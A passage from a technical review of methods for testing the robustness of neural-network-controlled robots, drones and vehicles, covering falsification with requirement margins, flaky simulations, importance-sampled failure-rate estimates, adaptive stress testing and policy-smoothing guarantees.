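| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

On MapGPT, ordinary Gaussian noise produced most of the effect, so the high rates there are due more to fragile agents than to a clever search. Some failures may not be due to the perturbation. With only 165 routes in the test, the two highest figures for Qwen3-VL can't be shares of the same number of routes, so the agent seems to have completed different numbers of routes in different unperturbed runs. If its results vary that much, repeating the unperturbed runs would show how many of these failures would have happened anyway.

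The experiment adds noise to every image, including those that enter the agent's history, so it can't separate errors caused by memory from errors caused by the current view. A test that perturbed only the first few images could separate them.

*NavTrust* (2026) measures how navigation agents perform under faults that nobody optimised to make them fail. Mild problems such as defocus or lens flare lowered success rates by about 6% to 7% on average. Blacked-out images lowered the success rates of three agents that use only a colour camera by 22% to 27%. Of two agents that also use depth images to build a map, one had a 15% drop and the other had none. However, agents with depth sensors often failed badly when the depth readings were corrupted, so a second sensor helps only if the agent can cope when that sensor is wrong.

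### Mirrors and general-purpose models

Tests of robot arms suggest that newer general-purpose models share some of this fragility. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors around simulated arms controlled by five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tasks involved handling objects rather than navigating. Without mirrors, the systems succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of runs. With mirrors, their success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, averaged over three mirror arrangements.

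Astra's success rate dropped the least. It succeeded in 65.0% of runs without mirrors, 62.5% with one mirror, 52.5% with two and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. With only 40 runs per arrangement, the 95% interval for its average drop is 1.7 to 20.0 percentage points.

A mirror is also an obstacle, so the researchers repeated some runs with panels of the same shape that didn't reflect. In the two-mirror setup, one system failed 25 times with the mirrors but not with the panels, while the reverse happened only twice. So the reflections themselves mattered, and some arms reached for an object's reflection instead of the object. Astra touched the mirrors in 85% of its two-mirror runs, more often than any other system, but the benchmark counts a run as successful if the arm completes the task, even if it hits a mirror. If any collision counted as a failure, Astra could have succeeded in at most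 15% of those runs.

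## Searching whole simulated runs for a violated requirement

A test that records only success or failure gives the same result for a robot that missed an obstacle by a centimetre and one that stayed well clear. Searching for failures requires knowing which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Engineers who test control systems measure this by writing the requirement as a formula and calculating how far each run was from violating it. They then vary properties of the scene, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, instead of individual pixels. In this section, "robustness" refers to the whole robot's robustness, although these engineers also use the word for something else.

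### The requirement margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. One such requirement is that a car's distance from the nearest obstacle always exceeds 1 m. If $d_t$ is the distance at time $t$, the requirement margin of a run is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 1)$$

For measured distances of 6, 3.2, 1.4 and 2.5 m, the differences are 5, 2.2, 0.4 and 1.5 m, so the margin is 0.4 m. If the third distance had been 0.7 m, the margin would have been −0.3 m and the run would have violated the requirement.

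For "always", the margin is the smallest value over time, and for "eventually", it is the largest. "A and B" has the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" has the larger. These rules reduce even a long requirement to a single number per run. Falsification is the search for a run with a negative margin. The program simulates a scene, calculates the margin, and uses it to choose the next scene. If a faster pedestrian lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.1 m, increasing the speed slightly more may make it negative.

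Researchers in this field usually call the margin "robustness", which is easily confused with a network's tolerance of perturbations. The margin describes a single completed run. The run above would still satisfy the requirement if every distance were 0.3 m shorter, but if the next run had slightly darker images, the network might miss the obstacle and the car might crash. A run can also have a large margin even though the network detected nothing, if nothing was in the car's way.

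### A pedestrian between parked cars

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) searched for critical runs in Webots, a robot simulator. The simulated car drives down a one-way street between parked cars, towards a vehicle that has stopped for two pedestrians at a crossing. A third pedestrian steps out between two vehicles, crosses in front of the car and then turns back.

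A neural network called SqueezeDet detects vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images, and a tracker estimates where they will go. A simple hand-written controller keeps the throttle constant until it predicts a collision, then brakes as hard as possible. It also steers away if the collision is close. The car has no radar or laser scanner to make up for a missed detection, so it probably depends more on its network than a typical self-driving car does.

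The perturbation set consists of scenes that vary in 16 properties. Thirteen have a short list of possible values: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of the test car and one parked car are continuous. Even with four values for each of these three, there are 31.25 billion combinations.

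Tuncali and colleagues reduced this number with a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every pair of values for any two properties. Their 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs, but could still miss a failure that needs a white car, a red shirt and fog together. The paper cites software studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find over 90% of failures, but that may not hold for neural networks.

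They compared three methods, each with 200 simulated runs per trial. One chose every scene at random. The other two ran the 47 tests first, then used the remaining 153 runs to test the most promising combinations of colours, models and fog, varying only the three continuous properties. One of these two methods chose these values at random, and the other used simulated annealing.

Simulated annealing makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. It sometimes also keeps a change that makes the score worse, so that it can escape a local optimum. In the usual version, it keeps a worse change with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the loss in score and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a loss of 0.2, the probability is 37% at a temperature of 0.2 and about 2% at 0.05.

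The score in this experiment was the absolute value of the margin, so the search looked for margins near zero instead of the lowest possible margin. Collisions were relatively easy to find with such a simple controller. Tuncali and colleagues wanted "glancing" cases, where the car barely avoids a collision or has one at very low speed, because a designer can use them to see where safe behaviour ends. Their requirement is roughly "if the car is moving, it is not in a collision", or equivalently "the car is not moving, or it is not in a collision". The margin of an "or" statement is the larger of the margins of its two parts, so a collision at walking pace or less has a margin only slightly below zero.

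Across 20 trials per method, annealing found margins closest to zero on average, followed by the covering array with random values and then by purely random scenes. The paper presents these results as fitted probability curves and doesn't report how many runs ended in a collision. The results are good evidence that annealing finds the boundary more precisely, but not that it finds more failures.

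The same kind of network error can have different consequences. In one test from the covering array, the network repeatedly failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. Annealing kept the colours and models, changed only the continuous properties, and found a run with similar detection failures in which the car drove into the back of that vehicle.

This method can miss failures because annealing never changes the colours, models or fog. If a combination has a large margin in its one covering-array test, the search may never return to it, even though a different pedestrian speed might have caused a crash. A collision may also be the controller's fault rather than the network's, since the controller might have braked too late even with perfect detections. Repeating the run with the true positions from the simulator would show which was responsible.

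### Finding errors on still images first

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) builds a similar check into its search. A simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measures the distance within 30 m. Beyond that, the emergency braking system depends on an image classifier to recognise the vehicle and trigger a warning mode.

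They simulate the car's approach with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. The starting speeds and distances that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second form the "region of uncertainty", where the classifier's answers could decide the outcome. They then look for images from this region that the real classifier gets wrong, and simulate the car's approach with those errors.

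The images showed a car on a desert road, with varying sideways position, distance and brightness. A sample of 1,000 images suggested that AlexNet, a widely used classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. The table gives the margins of the simulated runs, which are required to keep the distance to the vehicle above zero.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet's answer | Margin |
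|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Wrong | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Wrong | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right, after moving the vehicle sideways | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Wrong | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Right, after moving the vehicle sideways | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Wrong | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Wrong | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Wrong | 9.93 |

Three of the six misclassifications were harmless. At 25 mph, starting 5 m further back turned a crash into a safe stop. (The large negative values presumably arise because the model lets the car continue through the obstacle.) Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car only 4.88 m away, but this made no difference. At that distance, the braking system doesn't use the classifier, and the car would have crashed anyway from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph.

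Dreossi and colleagues also used Udacity's driving simulator to test a network that detects cows on the road. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but when they simulated drives with the misclassified images from their search, most of the drives ended in a collision.

Searching still images takes much less computation than simulating a drive for each one, but it covers only the properties the tester chose to vary. The region of uncertainty can also leave out dangerous scenes, because a classifier that is right some of the time can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car stops in time if it detects a crossing pedestrian throughout, and passes safely ahead of the pedestrian if it never does. If it detects the pedestrian late, it might slow down just enough to reach the crossing point when the pedestrian does. The method would exclude this scene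 because the run is safe with both imaginary classifiers. Tuncali and colleagues' search could find the scene because it scores complete runs with the real network.

### Gradients through the whole loop

Simulated annealing uses only one number from each run. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) get more information from each run by using linear approximations of the whole control loop, which standard engineering software can compute. They call the method gray-box because it needs these approximations but not the system's equations or the network's design.

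In a simplified version with one state $x$ and one outside input $w$, the loop behaves near a given run like

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,w_t$$

The number $a$ combines the physical system's behaviour with the network's response to it. If the run comes closest to a violation at step 3, changes $\delta w$ to the three earlier inputs shift the state at that step by

$$\delta x_3 = b\,(a^2\,\delta w_0 + a\,\delta w_1 + \delta w_2)$$

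With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the three changes have weights of 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. The search computes all three weights in one backward pass through the run. It then changes every input in the direction that moves the state towards the nearest violation, and simulates the run again.

They tested the method on a simulated steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Each method had 50 attempts, each with up to 60 seconds of computing time.

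| Search | Attempts that found a violation | Average lowest margin | Average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 |
| Random with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 |

That result is decisive for this system, although the violations are tiny compared with the permitted pressure range of 0.5. The search stops as soon as the margin is negative, so it did not look for larger ones. A small error in the model could still make such violations disappear. Gradient-based search alone, started from three different constant inputs, reduced the margin to less than 0.0004 but never below zero, so a wider search was also needed.

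A gradient search can't change a car's model or switch fog on, because these options have no small steps between them. The method also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks unless someone extends it. For a robot with a camera, the linear approximation would have to include how the image changes as the robot moves, much as the differentiable renderer does in the furniture experiments. The steam condenser has no camera, so the result of 50 out of 50 may not hold for a car.

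### When the same test gives different results

All these searches work best if the same scene always gives the same margin, which simulators often don't guarantee. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of this variation for a small rover, including the physics engine, floating-point rounding, the order in which the computer processes events, and message delays between programs. The neural network's computing time also varies. If the network takes slightly longer in one run, the brake command may arrive one image later, and every image after that will be different.

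Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the test or the program. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded these tests, which is reasonable when the aim is clean data. But runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe are the most likely to give a different result when repeated, so discarding flaky tests could remove many of the glancing cases that Tuncali and colleagues were looking for.

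Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, study how flaky simulations affect randomised searches. Flakiness could direct a search to the wrong scenes. If 200 scenes all have an average margin of 0.5 m, and the margin varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, about ten of the 200 runs will have a negative margin by chance. Those violations did happen in the simulator, but the search would concentrate on these ten scenes even though they are no more dangerous than the others.

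A tester can remedy this by running each scene several times, but a fixed number of runs then covers fewer scenes. With ten runs per scene, Tuncali and colleagues' budget of 200 runs would cover only 20 scenes, fewer than the covering array requires. The result for each scene also becomes a failure probability, which has to be estimated with separate methods.

Testers can also run the same test in two simulators and prioritize results on which they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this approach and notes that researchers have proposed very few others. Agreement is some evidence that a result isn't due to a quirk of one simulator, but the two may share an unrealistic simplification.

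*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages that the car's planning software receives during a run and replays them to that software alone, without repeating the whole simulation. This reproduced all 658 collision failures from the original tests, with the same result every time, and took 44% to 78% less time. Replay is useful for finding the fault in the planner, but it is an open-loop test. A corrected planner would move the car differently and receive different messages, so only a new simulation can show whether the correction prevents the crash.

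### Obstacles for a drone

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) included repeated runs in its search for dangerous drone flights. The tested controller was PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with an obstacle-avoidance module that the dissertation describes as using computer vision. The controller appears to contain no neural network, so the results are evidence about the search method and the simulator, not about a network's robustness.

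The dissertation's method, Surrealist, first recreates a real flight in simulation by adjusting an obstacle until the simulated path matches the recorded one. The test used a real drone's flight past a cargo container. From one starting guess, the search reduced the difference between the paths, measured along their whole length, from 383.5 to 63.2. Repeated runs of the same simulation differ by about 58.5, so a much closer match was hardly possible.

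A second search makes a safe simulated flight more dangerous. The drone starts with a route around one large block, and the program adds a second block and changes its position, size or angle. It tries each change in both directions and keeps whichever makes the flight more dangerous. It doubles the step size after several successes in the same direction and halves it if neither direction helps. The program simulates each arrangement ten times because the drone's path can vary widely between runs.

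The drone originally stayed at least 3.36 m from the obstacles, a margin of 1.86 m over the required 1.5 m. The search lowered the distance to zero, a margin of −1.5 m, after trying 37 arrangements on average. In the final arrangements, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came closer than 1.5 m in 84%. The dissertation's text attributes these rates to ten runs of a single arrangement, but ten runs can't produce either percentage. The rates are presumably averages over the ten repetitions of the search.

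If a scene has a 25% crash rate, a single run would miss the crash 75% of the time, while ten independent runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time. The average path of those runs would be a poor substitute for the separate paths. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half, its average path goes straight through it.

MazraehKhatiri's tools also became the basis of an international competition, which attracted 11 new test generators in its first two years. In 2024, each test was run five times, and its score came from those runs. A run earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, 2 points within 1 m and 1 point within 1.5 m. The 2025 rules limited each entry to 20 tests and added a separate score for how different the obstacle layouts were, so that a tool couldn't do well on both scores by submitting 20 versions of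 the same crash.

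## Estimating how often a driving agent fails

An effective search produces failures far more often than ordinary use would. To estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, a tester has to correct for how the search chose the test conditions. In this section, robustness refers to the whole agent, which includes both the trained network and the simulated vehicle or body it controls.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

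Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. One kind of agent drives a car in a racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 m. The perturbation set contains only ordinary starting conditions (track shape for the car and initial pose for the humanoid). The test leaves the agents' sensor readings unchanged.

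After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 runs. A network needs many examples of failure to learn to predict it, and collecting enough from the finished agent would have taken far more runs than training it. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from the agent's own training, when it fell more often. Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions.

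To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and tests the agent on it. It repeats this until the agent fails. Only the order of the predicted probabilities affects the choice, so the program would pick the same track or pose even if they were all ten times too high.

| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
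|---|---|---|
| Runs per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs per failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time per failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time per failure, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Measured in time, the gains are 27-fold and 61-fold, which are still large but much smaller than the gains measured in runs. Simply replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took about 10,000 runs on the humanoid, and for one agent none of the old failures recurred.

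The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. An agent that learns late in training to take bends faster might hit a wall on tracks that its slower versions handled, and the predictor would have few examples of such crashes.

### Turning found failures into a rate

Suppose 0.1% of ordinary starting conditions lead to a failure, and a search samples those conditions half the time. About 500 of 1,000 runs then fail, but that 50% rate depends on how the search samples. To get the agent's failure rate under ordinary conditions, the tester weights each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because the search sampled those conditions 500 times as often as they normally occur. The 500 failures then count as one failure in 1,000 runs, or 0.1%.

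This correction is called importance sampling, and its general formula is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting condition of run $i$, $p$ is that condition's probability in ordinary use, and $q$ is its probability in the search. The term $c_i$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. In the example, the standard error is about 0.003 percentage points. With 1,000 random runs, it would be about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate itself.

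The same starting condition can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the search draws each condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability. Suppose two poses are equally common, but the first always leads to a fall and the second does so 1% of the time. The search would draw the second a tenth as often as the first. Drawing it only a hundredth as often would give its rare failures very large weights and make the estimate erratic.

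Their estimator needed 750 runs on the driving task to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true failure rate, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, it needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than the gains in finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure but an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

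Better estimates also help choose which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The weighted estimates led to a version that was more than three times less likely to fail. The failure rate didn't fall steadily during training, so the latest version wasn't always the safest.

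The correction requires knowing how likely each condition is in ordinary use. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden trained a simulated lead car to make the car behind crash into it. They tested two networks as the driver of the car behind. The one trained by imitation learning crashed in 11,227 of 50,000 five-minute drives, or 22%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 16 of 50,000. The 22% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary traffic, because they didn't model how often a normal driver would speed up and brake in the patterns the lead car had learned.

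Earlier tests of the same two networks had found no collisions in ten hours of driving each. The imitation network had even looked safer, because it never came closer than 1.7 seconds behind the lead car, while the other came within 1.1 seconds. But ten hours is only 120 five-minute drives. If these are independent, finding no collisions is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 2.5% per drive.

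### Failures the search never samples

Now suppose the agent in the 0.1% example has a second group of failing conditions, just as common as the first, and the search never draws from it. The true failure rate is 0.2%, but the estimate stays at 0.1% and its standard error at 0.003 percentage points. The result looks precise, and nothing in it shows that half the failures are missing.

A very small chance of drawing from the second group barely helps. If the search draws from it once in 100,000 runs, the formula is correct on average, but about 99% of tests with 1,000 runs would miss the group and still give an estimate of about 0.1%. In nearly all the rest, a single failure would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 10%.

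Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to overestimate risks more often than it underestimates them, and the humanoid's predictor assigns higher risks to poses unlike those in its training data. They also checked their estimates against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs. This is good evidence that the search missed no large group of failures in these two tasks, but few testers could run that many trials.

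*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar predictor to choose training scenarios for walking and grasping robots. A share of the draws is made without regard to predicted risk, so that every scenario remains possible. If a tester took a tenth of the draws from ordinary conditions, no weight could exceed 10. However, 1,000 runs would then include only about 100 ordinary draws, which would have roughly a 10% chance of hitting a group that makes up 0.1% of conditions. For failures that the predictor doesn't expect, the search is no better than random testing with a tenth of the runs.

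*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make such estimates more reliable. It proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. Such a guarantee limits the error from having too few samples, but it doesn't correct for regions that the search never samples.

Random testing covers unexpected failures automatically, provided the runs are independent and their conditions match those of ordinary use. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 runs without a failure would be

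$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The same number of failure-free runs from an adversarial search doesn't give this bound, because the search may have missed the situations in which the agent fails.

The drawback of random testing is the amount of driving it requires. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same calculation, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per 100 million miles.

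### The most likely way to fail

So far, the search has chosen only how each run starts. A robot also meets disturbances during the run, such as a new error in its sensor readings at every step. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

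$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

Here $a_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, and $E$ is the set of failures. A second agent learns to choose the disturbances through reinforcement learning. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The agent also gets a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

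Suppose a car crashes if its position errors over three steps add up to 3 m, and each error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. One error of 3 m and two of zero would cause a crash, and so would three errors of 1 m. The log-probabilities, leaving out a constant that is the same for both, are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(3^2 + 0 + 0) = -4.5 \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2) = -1.5$$

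The three small errors are $e^3$, or about 20, times more likely, so the search prefers them.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for the most likely ways for aircraft using a prototype collision avoidance system to reach a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In that work, deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the earlier tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

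The reward can also keep the search from finding failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. Testers often prevent this by adding a hint, such as the distance between the car and a pedestrian, which works like the requirement margin in the previous section. Koren and Kochenderfer's method found failures without such a hint in simulated pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

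Until recently, researchers had tried these methods almost entirely on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test on a commercial planner, which drives a truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds an error to that vehicle's perceived position at every step. The lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m at 50 m.

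The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling, caused one in 3.1%. It trains a generative model on error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those.

These results don't conflict. By the calculation above, 2,000 random runs without a collision put the collision rate for this manoeuvre below about 0.15%, given these errors. The 94.6% and 3.1% are shares of runs that the methods had guided towards a collision, so neither is a failure rate for the truck.

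The newer method found failures that were far more likely than those found by adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures. Its collisions had an average log-probability of $-1{,}491$, compared with $-2{,}870$ for adaptive stress testing. Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing pushed the perceived position to the right before a collision, when only errors to the left were needed. It also tended to repeat one pattern. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the newer method's nine collisions to the planner. In the other four, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

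The meaning of "likely" depends on the error model. Warner and colleagues based theirs on a limit that an acceptable sensor should meet, not on measurements of a real sensor. Adding the log-probabilities of separate steps also treats their errors as independent. If a real sensor tends to be wrong in the same direction for a second or two, a steady error to the left would be much more likely than it is under the model.

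Even with a perfect error model, knowing the most likely failure wouldn't give the failure rate. An agent with one way to crash can have the same most likely failure as an agent with thousands of equally likely ways to crash, even though the second agent crashes far more often.

### Why a certificate for one image doesn't cover a run

None of these methods can prove that an agent will withstand every perturbation in a set. For single images, randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee by classifying many noisy copies. A tester could try to certify each of a robot's actions in this way. The run can't change if every action in it has a certificate, but after one uncertified action the robot may end up somewhere that the later certificates don't cover.

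Requiring every action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far from the paddle. An adversary can exploit this by saving its perturbations for when the ball is close.

Adding noise to every reading and reusing the single-image proof doesn't work either. That proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the perturbed one, which have the same bell-shaped distribution except that the perturbation shifts its centre by a fixed amount. In a run, the shift may not be fixed, because the adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing the effects of earlier ones.

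Suppose a robot turns left when the noise in its first reading is positive and right when the noise is negative. An adversary who sees the turn can increase the second reading after a left turn and decrease it after a right turn, so the second perturbation depends on the first noise value. The joint distribution of the perturbed readings is no longer the original distribution with a shifted centre, so the single-image proof doesn't apply.

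### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues handle this by certifying the result of the whole run instead of each action. In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading before choosing an action. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the run:

$$\sqrt{\|r_1\|^2 + \|r_2\|^2 + \dots + \|r_T\|^2} \le B$$

Here $r_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. With a budget of 1, the adversary can make one perturbation of size 1 or 100 perturbations of size 0.1. It may choose each one after seeing all the earlier states, readings and actions.

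If the agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when there is noise but no adversary, then for every adversary within the budget:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.999$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 3.09. A budget of $\sigma$ reduces this to 2.09, which gives a guaranteed success rate of 98.2%, so the failure rate could rise from 0.1% to 1.8%. The guaranteed success rate is 86.2% with a budget of $2\sigma$ and 53.6% with $3\sigma$.

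The proof first shows that an adversary gains nothing by acting randomly, because some fixed rule for choosing perturbations does at least as much damage. It then simplifies this rule step by step until the whole perturbation budget goes to a single number in the first reading. This doesn't weaken the worst case, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and only the total size of the perturbations matters. The problem then reduces to a single shift of a normal distribution, as it does for one image.

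Kumar and colleagues also construct a task in which an adversary reduces the success rate exactly to the bound, so no better formula is possible without assumptions about the task. The guarantee is statistical because the tester has to estimate $p$ from runs with noise. For example, 3,000 such runs without a failure would support $p = 0.999$ with 95% confidence. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per task. The guarantee applies only if the test conditions match the conditions of use.

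They tested policy smoothing on four simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and playing the video games Pong and Freeway. For the pole and for single-point games of Pong, the guaranteed performance was better than the measured performance of ordinary agents under attack. For a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 points, the guarantee was useless because the formula allows for a perturbation that can affect all later rewards, while losing one point in Pong has little effect on the next.

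A budget for the whole run is also very restrictive for a robot with a camera. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 8/255 uses about 2.6 of the budget. Doing so for 100 images uses about 26. For this to stay within $2\sigma$, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13, which would completely hide the picture.

Later work has improved the guarantees without removing this limit. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to bound the average total reward directly. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note that the guaranteed reward quickly drops to zero as the budget grows. For agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, their training method guarantees up to twice as much reward as earlier methods.

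*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the guarantees to a measure that also penalises variation between runs. Agents that learned to avoid risk generally had better guarantees than agents trained only for the highest average reward, especially with large budgets. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion made the guarantees worse, because the agents became too cautious to earn much reward.

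## A small rover: from simulation to hardware

Most of the closed-loop results so far come from simulators. A tester has to run the same perturbations on a real robot to find out whether the results hold on hardware. In October 2026, Sohail and colleagues reported such a test on a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed. In this section, robustness describes the whole robot, although Sohail and colleagues measured only the network's output when they searched for perturbations.

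### From 16,048 images to a few noisy circles

The program perturbs the camera image by adding random noise inside up to ten circles, each with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels. The circles stay in the same place in every image, a little like dirt on a lens, and cover less than 10% of it. The search varies only their positions and sizes.

A perturbation optimised on one image may depend on details of that image, so Sohail and colleagues wanted to optimise on many. Trying every candidate perturbation on all 16,048 images in their dataset would have taken too long, so they selected 51. They described each image by its visual features and the rover's speeds at that moment, because similar-looking scenes can require different turns. A clustering program used these descriptions to sort the images into 51 groups, and they took one image from each. The program labels images that fit no group as noise,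 so the selection probably leaves out some unusual views, such as those from a rover close to the edge of the track.

The second step maps which pixels influence the turning speed $f$, using a method called Integrated Gradients. It fades each image in from black and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full image). Suppose the output is twice a pixel's brightness up to a brightness of 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. At a brightness of 0.9, the ordinary gradient is zero, as if the pixel had no influence. The average gradient along the path is about 1.11, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 1, the pixel's full effect on the output. (A black pixel always scores zero, even if noise there would change the steering.)

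Adding up the sizes of each pixel's scores over the 51 images gives one map for the whole set. A pixel's chance of becoming the location of a new circle is proportional to its total.

The third step is an evolutionary search. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program takes an earlier perturbation, adds, removes, moves or resizes a circle, and applies the result to all 51 images. It then calculates two numbers:

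$$f_1 = \frac{1}{51}\sum_{x} |f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)|, \qquad f_2 = \text{number of pixels changed}$$

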